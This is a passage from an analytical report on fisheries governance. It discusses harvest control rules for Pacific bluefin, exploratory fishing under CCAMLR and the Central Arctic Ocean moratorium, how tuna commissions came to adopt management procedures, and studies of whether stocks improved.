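| Fish biology and fleet behavior | A substantial difference from the simulations | When new evidence appears |
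| Discards and catches by new fleets | More than the simulations assumed | When new evidence appears |

If scientists find evidence of exceptional circumstances, they report how serious the problem is and suggest responses, such as more research or a change to the procedure. The members then decide what to do. In most years the check should be routine. In 2026, for example, WCPFC's scientists reviewed its skipjack procedure and found no reason not to use it.

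Catches above the agreed limit do not normally count as exceptional, because members can control them. If they did, a state could exceed its quota and then argue that the rule no longer applied. In the eastern Pacific, however, scientists will consider whether catches above the limit in consecutive years are exceptional.

The bluefin clause is weakest where the tests showed the greatest need for it. It has a numerical test for biomass, but it doesn't specify how low "a low trend" in young fish must be or how long it must last. It also sets no catch limit while members discuss what to do. A stricter version for the invented stock might be: "If the survey of young fish averages less than 60 percent of its long-term mean for three years, scientists will report within four months. Until members adopt another measure, the catch limit will be the lower of the rule's output and 75 percent of the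 current limit." The figures are only illustrative, but with a default like this, delay would no longer favor continued fishing.

### Do simulations share their designers' blind spots?

One objection to this kind of testing is that scientists can only simulate problems they have thought of. If they wrongly believe that a stock breeds well at low numbers, they may build that belief into the simulated fish, and a dangerous rule will pass.

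The bluefin tests give this objection some support. In all 20 simulated versions, a stock reduced to 20 percent of its unfished spawning biomass still produces at least 91 percent of its normal number of young. The scientists tested the drop in recruitment on only one version, in which the figure is 99.9 percent, so they did not learn how a less resilient stock would respond. They also based the simulations on data from 1983 onward and assumed that each fleet would keep catching the same sizes of fish as in 2015–2022. ISC warned that its results may not apply if either assumption fails.

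The second assumption may fail soon. In August the joint working group recommended letting Japan and Korea convert part of their small-fish quota into large-fish quota in 2027–28, at 6.37 tonnes of large fish for each tonne of small fish, up from 1.47. Catching fewer young fish should help the stock, but the scientists have until 2028 to analyze the new ratio.

A rule can also pass every test and still produce the wrong catch limit if someone applies it incorrectly. Nakatsuka (2026), in *Report of the ISC Bluefin Working Group (PBFWG)*, disclosed a miscalculation in the first catch limits for some candidate rules. Correcting it lowered the yearly limit for small fish in the west from 4,392 to 3,844 tonnes under several of them. The test results did not change because the scientists had calculated these limits outside the simulation.

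Defenders of simulation can reply that yearly bargaining relies on the same assumptions about the stock, usually without writing them down or trying alternatives. WCPFC's *Pacific bluefin tuna (extended summary)* notes that ordinary projections for the stock assume full compliance and do not explicitly model deaths among discarded fish. The simulations allowed for discards and tested what would happen if they doubled. They also revealed the weakness over recruitment while members could still address it. ISC claims only that the method can rule out procedures that perform badly even in a simulation.

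This reply justifies using simulations to reject bad rules, but a rule that passes could still fail in a real fishery. Outside review can help. ICCAT's *Report of the Working Group on Stock Assessment Methods (WGSAM) Meeting* (2025) records that its scientists considered an external review of their simulation work and gave high priority to hiring a coordinator and standardizing documents. Those changes would make mistakes easier to spot but would not by themselves add scenarios the designers had missed.

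New kinds of data are a better check on shared assumptions. The Taiwanese longline index is an input to the bluefin rule and also helps scientists judge whether circumstances are exceptional, so an error in it could mislead them twice. The index may also be getting harder to interpret, because the fleet reached its quota early in 2024 and 2025 and stopped fishing in mid-June. Japan's troll survey provides separate evidence about young fish. Japanese scientists are also developing a way to estimate the number of spawning adults from genetic kinship between fish. This method doesn't depend on how quickly a fleet fills its quota.

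## Starting new and exploratory fisheries under cautious limits

Scientists could simulate Pacific bluefin because fleets had recorded their catches for decades. When nobody has fished a stock before, scientists have almost no data to put into a simulation, and the quickest way to get some is to start fishing. Article 6(6) of the Fish Stocks Agreement lets states do this, but only under cautious limits until scientists can judge the effects.

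### What Article 6(6) requires

The UN Fish Stocks Agreement requires states to adopt cautious measures for a new or exploratory fishery "as soon as possible", including limits on catch and fishing effort. States must keep these measures until they have enough data to assess how the fishery affects the stock's long-term sustainability. They must then adopt measures based on that assessment, which must, "if appropriate", let the fishery grow gradually.

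Fisheries have often expanded before anyone knew the size of the stock. One vessel finds fish, others follow, and the catch grows until it starts to fall. Scientists can work out how large the stock used to be only after that decline begins, when crews, processors and lenders already depend on the fishery. Managers can use a provisional reference point to decide when to cut back an existing fishery, but Article 6(6) is meant to apply earlier, while a fishery is still small.

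The paragraph's "as soon as possible" could mean after fishing has started, and the treaty doesn't define a new fishery or say how much data is enough. Article 8(2) helps a little by requiring states to consult in good faith and without delay when someone is developing a new fishery. Swan adds that managers should hold a growing fishery steady once it reaches its target reference point, and severely curtail or stop its development if it approaches or reaches its limit.

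### Orange roughy and the cost of measuring late

Orange roughy is a deep-sea fish that can live for more than a century and doesn't breed until it is about 30. It gathers in dense shoals over seamounts, so trawlers can keep making large catches from a shrinking stock, as they did with northern cod. Fleets off New Zealand and Australia fished down several stocks before scientists understood how slowly the species grows.

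To show the effect, we can cut the invented stock's growth rate from its usual 0.4 to 0.04. Its unfished biomass is still 1,000 thousand tonnes, but its MSY falls from 100 thousand tonnes a year to 10 thousand. The table compares an unrestricted fleet that catches 100 thousand tonnes a year with a fleet limited to 15 thousand.

| Years of fishing | Biomass with a catch of 100 (thousand tonnes) | Biomass with a catch of 15 (thousand tonnes) |
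|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 528 | 931 |
| 9 | 164 | 883 |

If scientists need five years of data for a first assessment, the unrestricted fleet will have removed almost half the stock before they finish. If states then argue for another four years, the stock will fall below its limit of 200 and need about 40 years without fishing to return to 500, compared with about five years at the usual growth rate.

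The cautious limit of 15 is also too high, at 50 percent above MSY, but after five years it has reduced the stock by only 7 percent. A first limit can therefore be too high without doing much harm, as long as it is small compared with the stock and states correct it later.

Nobody knows the size of a stock that has never been fished, so nobody can be sure whether a given catch is small. The Antarctic fisheries commission avoids this problem by basing the first limit on how much fishing scientists need for their data.

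### The Antarctic procedure

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean, where some fisheries expanded before the Commission had enough information to manage them. Under CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 21-02* (2019), exploratory fishing "should not be allowed to expand faster than the acquisition of information". COLTO, a toothfish industry group, says a fishery counts as "new" if, for example, nobody has ever submitted catch and effort data for it. A new fishery then becomes exploratory.

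A member that wants to take part must notify CCAMLR by 1 June before the season, or it may not authorize its vessels to fish. The notification identifies the vessels and includes a plan covering the target species, area, gear and largest proposed catch. As far as it can, the member also reports what it knows about the stock and similar fisheries elsewhere. In four areas, members that want to fish for toothfish must also submit a research plan for scientists to review.

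CCAMLR's Scientific Committee writes a data collection plan, which lists the data it needs for a stock assessment and can direct vessels to particular places. Each year the commission sets a catch limit "not substantially above" the amount needed to collect those data.

Every vessel must carry a scientific observer and use only the gear named in its plan. A member that hasn't submitted the required data from the latest season must stop exploratory fishing until it submits them and the scientists have had a chance to review them. This gives members a strong incentive to report.

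A fishery stops being exploratory when scientists have enough information to estimate its potential yield from the stock's distribution, abundance and age structure, to review its effects on related species, and to advise on catch levels. The measure sets no deadline for this. The latest version, CCAMLR's *Mesure de conservation 21-02* (2025), keeps the same test and duties.

### Toothfish in the Ross Sea

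The Ross Sea region has an exploratory longline fishery for Antarctic toothfish. CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 41-09* (2025) set the limits for the season from 1 December 2025 to 31 August 2026.

| Part of the fishery | Catch limit (tonnes) | Fish to tag per tonne caught |
|---|---|---|
| North of 70°S, outside the marine protected area | 623 | 1 |
| South of 70°S, outside the marine protected area | 2,163 | 1 |
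| Special Research Zone, inside the protected area | 428 | 3 |
| New Zealand's survey of the Ross Sea shelf | 64 | Set by its research plan |
| Total | 3,278 | |

Separate limits stop the fleet from taking the whole catch in one place. To estimate the size of the stock, crews release tagged fish and scientists count how many turn up in later catches. If vessels release 4,000 tagged fish and one fish in every 500 caught later has a tag, the stock contains about 2 million fish, provided the tagged fish survive and mix with the others. A fleet that caught its full limits in the first three areas would have to tag at least 4,070 fish. Crews also have to notice and return the tags, because every missed tag makes the stock look larger. COLTO has advertised a prize draw for returned tags, with a pool of 1,000 Australian dollars.

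Each vessel in the Ross Sea must carry two observers, one appointed under CCAMLR's international scheme. The whole fleet may take no more than 160 tonnes of skates and rays and 487 tonnes of grenadiers, deep-sea fish that longlines catch by accident.

The measure also has thresholds for individual vessels. If a vessel hauls up a tonne or more of any one by-catch species on a single line, it must move at least five nautical miles away and stay away from the spot for at least five days. If its grenadier catch exceeds both 1.5 tonnes and 16 percent of its toothfish catch in each of two ten-day periods, it must stop fishing in that part of the area for the rest of the season. A vessel that catches three seabirds may set its lines only at night.

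These are small-scale versions of the pre-agreed responses that Annex II calls for. The captain knows the threshold and the response before sailing, and delegates don't have to meet before the vessel moves. The captain still has to obey, which is one reason for having observers on board.

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation has a similar procedure for the high seas farther north. Members must submit plans for fishing and data collection, scientists review them, and the commission sets a precautionary catch limit. The South Pacific body can treat an abandoned fishery as exploratory again after a long gap, whereas CCAMLR has a separate category for "lapsed" fisheries, according to the UK Government's *Guidance on CCAMLR Fisheries*.

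### The halt in the Central Arctic Ocean

CCAMLR allows some fishing so that scientists can learn about a stock. In the Central Arctic Ocean, states have agreed not to start commercial fishing until they know more. Until recently, ice covered the high seas there all year. The area is about 2.8 million square kilometers, slightly larger than the Mediterranean, according to a treaty briefing by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *中央北極海無規制公海漁業防止協定* (2025).

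Ten parties signed the Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement (CAOFA) in Ilulissat, Greenland, on 3 October 2018, and it came into force on 25 June 2021. Five have coasts around the area: Canada, Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands), Norway, Russia and the United States. The others are China, the European Union, Iceland, Japan and South Korea.

Under the *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, which Fisheries and Oceans Canada publishes in full, the parties run a joint research program and meet at least every two years to consider whether the fish could support a sustainable commercial fishery. If they think they could, the parties can start negotiating a new regional fisheries body. Once those talks are under way and the parties have agreed on ways to keep the stocks sustainable, they can also adopt interim rules for fishing.

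All of these decisions need consensus, so a single party can block the start of fishing, just as a single member of other bodies can block a cut. However, a party may also authorize commercial fishing under the rules of an existing regional body, and the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission covers part of the area. In June 2025 the parties asked their chair to work out how to cooperate with that commission, according to CAOFA's *Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2025).

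The halt is also temporary. The agreement lasts for 16 years, until June 2037, and then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects, so a single party could end it in 2037. Any party can leave earlier with six months' notice. The parties acknowledge that their duties under other international law, including those reflected in the Fish Stocks Agreement, would continue if the agreement ended.

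### Exploratory fishing in the Arctic

The agreement allows exploratory fishing only under common rules that the parties were supposed to adopt by June 2024. The rules must limit the duration, scope and scale of the fishing. A party would have to base its exploratory fishing on sound science, notify the other parties and let them comment, then monitor the fishing and report the results.

The parties missed the deadline after failing to agree at a meeting in Incheon, South Korea, as WWF's *Fishing in the Central Arctic Ocean must wait* reported. A year later in Tromsø, Norway, they were still discussing how to approve fishing plans, protect fragile seabed habitats and inspect vessels at sea. A working group met again in Tokyo in February 2026 (Inuit Circumpolar Council, 2026). WWF's *A milestone for the Central Arctic Ocean, a source of hope*, published just before the parties met in Brussels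 that June, noted that they still had not agreed on conditions.

The missed deadline hasn't weakened the halt, because no party may authorize exploratory fishing until the rules exist.

### Why states accepted the halt

Distant-water states had feared moratoria in the 1990s, but they could accept this one largely because it closed no existing fishery. Unlike the closure of the northern cod fishery, it put no crews out of work. Balton (2026), in *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working*, notes that nobody has ever fished commercially in the Central Arctic Ocean. The parties thought commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable there in the near future.

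Balton, who chaired the negotiations, argues that each side also gained something. The United States limited foreign fishing near Alaska, and the Asian states won recognition as participants in Arctic affairs. None of them had to give up the possibility of fishing later. Japan's foreign ministry lists securing fishing opportunities among its reasons for joining.

The halt has survived the breakdown in relations with Russia since 2022, and Balton reported in June 2026 that it was still in place. But this is weak evidence that it would withstand commercial pressure if a valuable stock moved north. In *The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium*, Calderwood and Ulmer (2023) call it a rare example of the precautionary principle in fisheries management. Such examples are probably rare because states seldom negotiate before anyone has a fleet to protect.

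### Research as a cover for fishing

Exploratory fishing pays for itself because vessels sell the fish they catch while collecting data. This makes research possible in remote seas where surveys are expensive, but it also gives members a reason to exaggerate how much fishing the research needs. Oceans North's *Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement Meeting Ends with Step Forward for Conservation* (2024) calls for enforcement to ensure any exploratory fishing in the Arctic is solely scientific.

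The boundary is hard to enforce. For 2025/26, CCAMLR (2025) allowed Ukraine and South Korea to catch 400 tonnes of toothfish as research in another part of the Southern Ocean, six times the limit for New Zealand's Ross Sea survey. The larger limit may be justified, because a survey of a little-known area could need more fishing, but we can't tell from the tonnage alone.

Scientists might be able to get the same information from a smaller catch if vessels tagged more fish. The number of tagged fish that vessels recapture is roughly proportional to the number they release multiplied by the number of fish they catch later. If a fleet halved its catch but tagged four fish per tonne instead of one, it would release twice as many tagged fish and recapture about as many as before. Crews would have to release more fish that they could have sold, and some of the released fish would die, but vessels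 in the Special Research Zone must already tag three per tonne. Members that defend a high limit on research grounds should have to explain why more tagging wouldn't be enough.

The Arctic agreement is looser about scientific research that involves catching fish, which parties may carry out without waiting for the exploratory rules. They must make sure the research doesn't undermine the halt, but the agreement only encourages them to tell one another about it.

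### Data that never suffice

Vessels have fished for toothfish in the Ross Sea since the late 1990s, yet CCAMLR still classed the fishery as exploratory in 2025/26. The limit of 3,278 tonnes is about 50 times the amount set aside for New Zealand's survey, and it is hard to believe that scientists need a catch that large to get data. "Exploratory" now seems to mean close monitoring more than a small catch. The label still has some value, because vessels must keep carrying observers and tagging fish. But the test no longer controls a fishery's growth if the fishery can reach commercial size without passing it.

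The Arctic has the opposite problem, since there are no fishing vessels to collect data. Scientists depend on national research programs, and in 2025 the chair of the agreement's scientific group asked the parties for more resources. A party that wants the halt to continue indefinitely has little reason to pay for research that might end it, while one that wants to fish can wait and object to renewal in 2037. Both would have more reason to support the research if they agreed now on what data they would need to open a fishery and who would collect the data.

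### Late entrants

Cautious limits leave little room for newcomers. In one Antarctic area, CCAMLR's *Mesure de conservation 41-05* (2025) restricts exploratory toothfish fishing to two Australian and two French vessels. A small group may produce more consistent data, but its members also gain experience and a catch record they can cite if the fishery grows.

Article 8(3) of the Fish Stocks Agreement bars regional bodies from setting membership terms that discriminate against states with a "real interest" in the fishery. Article 10 requires members to agree on how they will accommodate newcomers' fishing interests, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a share. A regional body could agree, before the fishery becomes valuable, to reserve part of any future increase in the catch for new members, because current members would give up less by agreeing then.

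States outside the original ten can join the Arctic agreement only by invitation. In June 2025 the parties were still discussing a procedure for inviting them, based on a Canadian proposal about what counts as a real interest. Keeping the group small makes consensus easier, but a state that has not joined has not promised to keep its vessels out of the area.

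## Getting regional bodies to adopt the rules, and whether stocks did better

The states that halted fishing in the Central Arctic Ocean had no fleets there to protect, but most regional bodies have to apply a harvest control rule to a fishery that already supports crews and canneries. The table shows when NAFO and the tuna commissions adopted rules for some of their main stocks. For North Atlantic albacore and Indian Ocean skipjack, it gives the date of a simple rule adopted some years before the full management procedure.

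| Body | Stock | Limit, or nearest equivalent | Rule adopted | Years since 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAFO | Greenland halibut | None in the rule, which followed survey trends | 2010 | 15 |
| Southern bluefin commission | Southern bluefin | None at first, only a goal of rebuilding to 20% of unfished biomass | 2011 | 16 |
| Indian Ocean commission | Skipjack | 20% of unfished biomass | 2016 | 21 |
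| ICCAT | North Atlantic albacore | 40% of the biomass that produces MSY | 2017 | 22 |
| Indian Ocean commission | Bigeye | 50% of the biomass that produces MSY | 2022 | 27 |
| ICCAT | Atlantic bluefin (two stocks) | 40% of "dynamic" biomass at MSY | 2022 | 27 |
| WCPFC | Skipjack | 20% of unfished biomass | 2022 | 27 |
| WCPFC and IATTC | North Pacific albacore | 14% of unfished biomass | 2023 | 28 |
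| ICCAT | North Atlantic swordfish | 40% of the biomass that produces MSY | 2024 | 29 |
| ICCAT | Western Atlantic skipjack | 40% of the biomass that produces MSY | 2025 | 30 |
| WCPFC | South Pacific albacore | 20% of unfished biomass | 2025 | 30 |
| WCPFC and IATTC | Pacific bluefin | None, but the rule changes at 7.7% of unfished biomass | 2026 | 31 |

Eight of the twelve rows date from 2022 or later. The twelve rows cover 11 of the world's 23 major tuna stocks, since Atlantic bluefin counts as two and swordfish and halibut are not tunas. In July 2026, the International Seafood Sustainability Foundation (ISSF), a group backed by tuna companies, counted nine stocks under fully implemented rules in *More Tuna Stocks Meet MSC Sustainability Criteria in 2026 Assessment* (2026), up from seven in the previous edition. ISSF probably left out South Pacific albacore and Pacific bluefin because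 their procedures were not yet operating.

Coverage is slightly better by weight. About 52 percent of the world's tuna catch came from stocks with adopted procedures, according to ISSF's *97% of Global Tuna Catch Comes from Stocks at Healthy Abundance Levels* (2026). All four bluefin stocks have a procedure, compared with one of the four bigeye stocks and none of the four yellowfin stocks.

### Why adoption took decades

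Skipjack in the western Pacific was a fairly easy case because the stock was large and healthy, but putting a harvest strategy into practice still took ten years. *Development of Harvest Strategies in the WCPFC* (Soh and Scott, 2026) traces the steps. WCPFC's members committed to harvest strategies in 2014 and agreed on a target for skipjack in 2015. Scientists spent the rest of the decade on simulations. The members adopted a procedure in 2022, the scientists ran it in 2023, and fleets began to fish under it in 2024.

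Simulation takes so long partly because members are still working out what they want from it. For South Pacific albacore, WCPFC first chose a target of 56 percent of unfished biomass, to raise longline catch rates 8 percent above their 2013 level. Scientists then found that the same biomass gave different catch rates in different simulated stocks. They had to recalculate the target to deliver the 8 percent on average, and work out how fast catches must fall to reach it. The members eventually settled on a different interim target, 4 percent below the stock's average level in 2017–2019.

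Adopting rules is harder when species swim together. Purse seiners, which encircle schools with a net, catch young bigeye and yellowfin while fishing for skipjack, so a rule for one species changes the catch of the others. WCPFC's scientists found that the commission could not meet its existing aims for both bigeye and yellowfin. The commission decided to choose a bigeye target first and then see how that would affect yellowfin.

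The first bigeye procedure scientists tested controlled only the tropical longline fishery, which takes about 27 percent of the bigeye catch. In some simulations, that fishery's catches rose by 10 to 50 percent while the fish on its grounds became scarcer. In December 2025, members asked for versions that would control purse seiners too. This made the tests more realistic but brought another group of fleets into the argument.

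Scientists can disagree as well. *SC22 in Apia* (Blaha 2026) recounts that in August 2026 WCPFC's scientific committee praised a new bigeye assessment as its most advanced yet but could not agree on which of the assessment's models to use. One set of 80 models gave an 18.6 percent chance that the stock was already below its limit, and a narrower set of 34 gave 23.6 percent. WCPFC tests procedures against a maximum risk of 20 percent. That standard applies to a procedure's future performance, not the stock's present state, but delegates could easily quote the lower figure as reassuring and the higher one as alarming. Weighting the two sets equally would give 21.1 percent. Some members proposed weighting them 60 to 40 instead, which would change the result by only half a point.

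When WCPFC met in Port Vila, Vanuatu, from 30 November to 5 December 2026, four questions about bigeye were still open. *WCPFC23 to decide bigeye Tuna catch limits and Fishing rules* (Ligaiula, 2026) lists them as the target, the area the rules would cover, the conditions for negotiating fishing limits, and whether to cap changes between periods. Members settled only the target, which PINA's *WCPFC23 closes with progress on bigeye tuna and interim arrangements* (2026) gives as about 94 percent of the stock's average level in 2012–2015. This target, roughly 32 percent of unfished biomass, was the lowest of the three that scientists had tested. All three kept the risk of crossing the limit below 20 percent in the simulations, so members could choose the lowest without breaking their own safety standard. But early results suggested that even the higher targets might leave fewer yellowfin than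 the commission wants.

Consensus makes each of these choices slower, because a member that is content with its present catch can block a rule without losing anything. The need for consensus doesn't explain everything, since the same members agreed on a skipjack rule in 2022. They could do so partly because the rule works from agreed baselines that already settle roughly how the main fisheries share the stock, so they did not have to negotiate a new division. The rule produces a multiplier, which raises or lowers each main fishery from its baseline, such as the purse seine fleet's effort in 2012. If the multiplier is 0.9, each of these fisheries drops to 90 percent of its baseline.

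### South Pacific albacore

The albacore rule produces a single total in tonnes, which the members have to divide. Several Pacific island states that depend heavily on this fishery had pressed for a management procedure for years, and WCPFC adopted one in Manila in December 2025. PINA's *WCPFC adopts landmark South Pacific albacore management procedure after years of deadlock* (2025) quotes the WCPFC chair, Josie Tamate, who had made it her top priority, as saying she was "very, very happy".

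The procedure covers longline and troll vessels south of 10°S. It sets a catch limit every three years, using data that are two years old, and caps the change from one period to the next. It treats catches farther north and in the eastern Pacific as fixed at recent levels. If those catches grow, the procedure can only compensate by cutting the catch limit for the fleets it covers. WCPFC and IATTC have set up a joint working group to deal with this, as they did for Pacific bluefin.

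Under the Manila measure, the members left the division of the catch to a workshop in 2026, and by December 2026 they still had not agreed on it. They accepted a total limit of 56,096 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029 and promised to stay within it and report their catches, according to PINA's *WCPFC23 agrees on new albacore rules* (2026). The measure that puts this limit into effect runs only through 2027, so the members will have to agree again before 2028.

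Tamate blamed the failure on consensus decision-making and on the catch records that members were using to argue for shares. Distant-water fleets have longer records of fishing on the high seas than island states, which fish mostly in their own zones and whose fleets are still growing. Basing shares on past catches would therefore give distant-water fleets most of the high-seas fish, while allowing for development would take fish from them. Members cannot use a stock assessment to decide which is fairer.

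A total catch limit without shares for each member is better than no limit, but it gives each member only a weak reason to hold back, because any later cut caused by one member's extra catch falls on the whole group. ICCAT, for example, has a total limit for Atlantic yellowfin but no agreed shares, and catches have exceeded the limit for 12 years, according to World Fishing's *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (2026). ICCAT's scientists have repeatedly asked for an allocation. At the November 2026 meeting in Portugal, nobody circulated a common negotiating text until the day before it ended. Europêche, which represents European fishing companies, warned that a new assessment in 2027 could lower the limit and make the shares even harder to negotiate.

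Still, WCPFC probably would not have adopted the albacore procedure if members had insisted on settling the shares at the same time. Any harm from leaving the shares out depends on how long they remain unsettled, and on whether catches stay below 56,096 tonnes in the meantime.

### The eastern Pacific

At its September 2026 meeting in Lisbon, IATTC adopted the Pacific bluefin procedure but failed to agree on a joint one for bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack. De Augustinis reported that the proposed framework would have been the first of its kind, because a decline in any one of the three species would have restricted fishing for all of them.

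A joint rule makes biological sense because the same nets catch yellowfin, skipjack and bigeye. One possible reason to resist it is that a fall in bigeye could have closed the fishery for the other two species for part of the year. Bigeye made up only 3 percent of the catch in the eastern Pacific between January and August 2026, when fleets caught about 314,000 tonnes of yellowfin, 218,000 of skipjack and 16,000 of bigeye.

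In 2025, IATTC members rejected Ecuador's proposal for a tropical tuna strategy, according to the IATTC minutes. They instead passed *Resolution C-25-01* (2025), which kept the existing measures through 2026 and could extend them to 2028 if the simulation work confirmed that they were effective. For the Lisbon meeting, the European Union proposed, in a draft that IATTC published, using one of the tested procedures on an interim basis to set how many days a year purse seiners must stay in port.

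IATTC does have an older interim harvest control rule for these species. In 2026, after a new assessment showed bigeye in better condition, that rule would have let the commission relax its restrictions substantially and allow more fishing. IATTC's *Staff recommendations to the Commission* advised against applying the rule directly that year. The scientific staff preferred small steps within a tested procedure, which would leave time to collect data and reduce the uncertainty in the assessment.

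All three stocks were healthy when the Lisbon meeting failed, so the delay does little harm for now. But members missed a chance to adopt a rule when it should have been easiest to accept, because no fleet faced an immediate cut.

### What broke deadlocks elsewhere

Seafood buyers have some influence over regional bodies. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) certifies seafood as sustainable, and the latest version of its standard gives more weight to harvest control rules, according to World Fishing's *Tuna stocks improve, management lags*. A company that wants the label can't write such a rule itself, so it has to lobby the regional body. ISSF and the Global Tuna Alliance, a group of tuna buyers, joined The Pew Charitable Trusts in asking ICCAT for a management procedure for western Atlantic skipjack. ICCAT adopted one in November 2025 and set a catch limit of 30,844 tonnes a year for 2026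 to 2028, according to SeafoodSource's *ICCAT adopts skipjack management procedure, increases Atlantic bluefin TAC*.

Industry groups put similar pressure on IATTC in 2026. An officer of the Global Tuna Alliance said buyers were worried that IATTC was falling behind other commissions, and SeafoodSource's *Businesses, NGOs pushing for IATTC to adopt management procedures for tropical tuna* reported that a coalition of North American seafood companies was also asking for management procedures. The groups did not succeed. Market pressure seems to help most when a commission's members do not seriously disagree about who would bear the cuts.

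Crises have also pushed governments to adopt rules. Southern bluefin was at roughly 5 percent of its unfished level when its commission adopted the first tuna procedure, and Pacific bluefin had fallen to 2 percent before its two commissions began work on theirs. But a crisis is an unreliable way to get a rule. Pacific bluefin had mostly recovered by the time its procedure was ready, and Indian Ocean yellowfin has had a rebuilding plan since 2016 but still has no procedure. Bluefin also had an advantage over yellowfin because fleets usually catch bluefin separately, so a rule for it does not shut down a skipjack fishery.

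Many of the bodies in the table made progress by adopting temporary rules. WCPFC called its skipjack and albacore procedures "interim", which let doubtful members agree without feeling permanently bound. The drawback is that an interim procedure is easier to change. In December 2025 WCPFC extended the first skipjack period from three years to four, moving the next run from 2026 to 2027, to line it up with other tuna measures. That was a reasonable administrative change for a healthy stock, but members could also extend a period when a cut is due.

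In 2026 the Indian Ocean tuna commission agreed on a total catch limit and national quotas for yellowfin for 2027 and 2028. Saving Seafood reports that this made it the first tuna commission with catch allocations for skipjack, bigeye and yellowfin. The industry welcomed the decision, while conservationists pointed to the stock's long history of overfishing and how hard it is to monitor.

### Whether tuna stocks improved

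Tuna stocks are in much better condition than they were a decade ago. FAO counted 66 percent of them as sustainably fished in 2019 and 87 percent in 2021, according to Miller (2025), in *Management Procedures & Management Strategy Evaluation*. FAO's 2026 review put the share at just over 91 percent, and those stocks supplied more than 99 percent of the tuna landed from assessed stocks, according to MSC's *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026). FAO's 2025 review put the share for marine stocks overall at 64.5 percent.

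The share of stocks counted as healthy depends on the definition. ISSF classed 74 percent of the 23 major stocks as having healthy abundance, the rest as intermediate, and none as overfished. Sixteen of the 23 now meet the MSC standard, up from 12 in the previous edition.

FAO credits management procedures with part of the improvement. According to a text on its tuna statistics on the blog World Tuna Day (2026), procedures have helped to rebuild depleted stocks and keep others healthy. But they can't explain most of the rise from 66 to 87 percent, which is equivalent to about five of 23 stocks. The rise came before 2022, when only southern bluefin, Indian Ocean skipjack and North Atlantic albacore had a rule. Ordinary catch limits, better assessments and good spawning years must have caused much of it.

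Southern bluefin tuna is the best evidence for using a procedure, because it has been managed under one the longest. The stock has grown from about 5 percent of its unfished level to more than 20 percent. But its commission had already cut the catch limit by a fifth before it adopted the procedure, so even in this case the procedure can't be credited with all of the growth.

### Studies that compare many stocks

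In *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020), Ray Hilborn and colleagues compiled trends in abundance and fishing pressure for scientifically assessed stocks, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached managers' target levels. In regions with little management, fishing pressure was about three times as high and stocks were half as abundant.

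This comparison can't separate the effect of a rule from the effect of money. A country that can pay for yearly surveys can usually also pay for patrol boats, and can support fishing crews while a stock recovers. Assessed stocks might have done better even without a harvest control rule.

Michael Melnychuk and colleagues reduced this problem in *Identifying management actions that promote sustainable fisheries* (2021). They compiled the management history of 288 fish and shellfish populations and followed each one over time, so lasting differences between countries mattered less. Saving Seafood (2021) quotes Melnychuk's main conclusion, that "more management attention devoted to fisheries is leading to better outcomes". Rebuilding plans had the largest effect on overfished stocks. Harvest control rules and a country's ratification of international fishing agreements also helped reduce overfishing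 and rebuild biomass.

This is the most direct evidence for the kind of rule the Fish Stocks Agreement calls for, but it could make rebuilding plans look more effective than they are. Governments tend to start a plan when a stock is near its lowest point, and some stocks would have recovered from there anyway. They also tend to adopt several measures at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed.

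*Seventy years of tunas, billfishes, and sharks as sentinels of global ocean health* (2022), by Maria José Juan-Jordá and colleagues, tracked the extinction risk of 52 populations since 1950. The risk rose until about 2008, then began to fall for tunas and billfishes but kept rising for sharks. The same fleets catch all three groups in the same waters, so the commissions' much closer management of tunas is a more likely explanation for the difference than changes in the ocean. Sharks also breed more slowly, which accounts for some of the gap. The fall began three years before the first tuna procedure, so the study supports fisheries management in general more than rules agreed in advance.

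### The Duke analysis of regional bodies

Gabrielle Carmine and her colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion in 2025. They scored 16 regional bodies on 100 questions about their policies, such as whether violations have consequences. The average score was 45.5 out of 100, according to Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers* (2025). Scores ranged from 29.5 for the North Atlantic salmon body to 61.5 for WCPFC. On average, 56 percent of the stocks these bodies target were overexploited or collapsed.

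Bodies with higher scores did not have healthier stocks. Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly (2010) had also found no link between 18 bodies' policies on paper and their results in practice. Carmine suggested that bodies react too late for good policies to help, or that enforcement is weak even where policies look good on paper, as Georgetown University's *High Seas at Risk* reports.

Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison is a weak test of harvest control rules. The policy scores are from the end of 2021 and the stock figures are from 2018, so a rule adopted in between could raise a body's score but could not have affected its stock figures. Eight of the twelve rules in the table were adopted after 2021. With only 16 bodies, a correlation would also have to be about 0.5 or stronger to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a moderate benefit could easily go unnoticed.

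The stock figures are also a problem. They come from Sea Around Us, a research group that judges a stock's condition largely by comparing its catch with the highest catch on record. If managers cut the catch of a depleted stock from 100 thousand tonnes to 40 thousand so that it can rebuild, this method may class the stock as overexploited because of the cut. FAO relies more on stock assessments, which is one reason it rates tuna stocks as much healthier.

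Carmine and her colleagues did find five practices that went with healthier stocks, including cutting the allowable catch after overfishing, keeping marine protected areas, and banning ships from transferring fish at sea. The result for catch cuts is encouraging because Article 6(4) requires something close to that. But testing 100 practices at the usual 5 percent level would be expected to produce about five significant results by chance. The finding about catch cuts is more believable than this suggests, because Melnychuk's study found much the same thing with different data.

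### Comparing stocks with and without a rule

A fairer test would compare tuna stocks with and without a procedure under the same commission, with similar data and the same member governments. This comparison currently shows little, because ISSF found none of the 23 stocks overfished, although about half had no procedure. In the western Pacific, neither bigeye nor skipjack is overfished, though only skipjack has a procedure.

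The difference should appear when stocks decline, but most of the new procedures have not yet been through a decline. Western Pacific fleets fished for skipjack below the permitted level in 2024. North Pacific albacore was almost certainly not overfished in its 2026 assessment, which WCPFC received with no exceptional circumstances reported. The procedures for Atlantic and Pacific bluefin have recently allowed larger catches. Members have found it easy to follow rules that require so little, but this is weak evidence of what they would do if a rule required them to cut their catch by a quarter.

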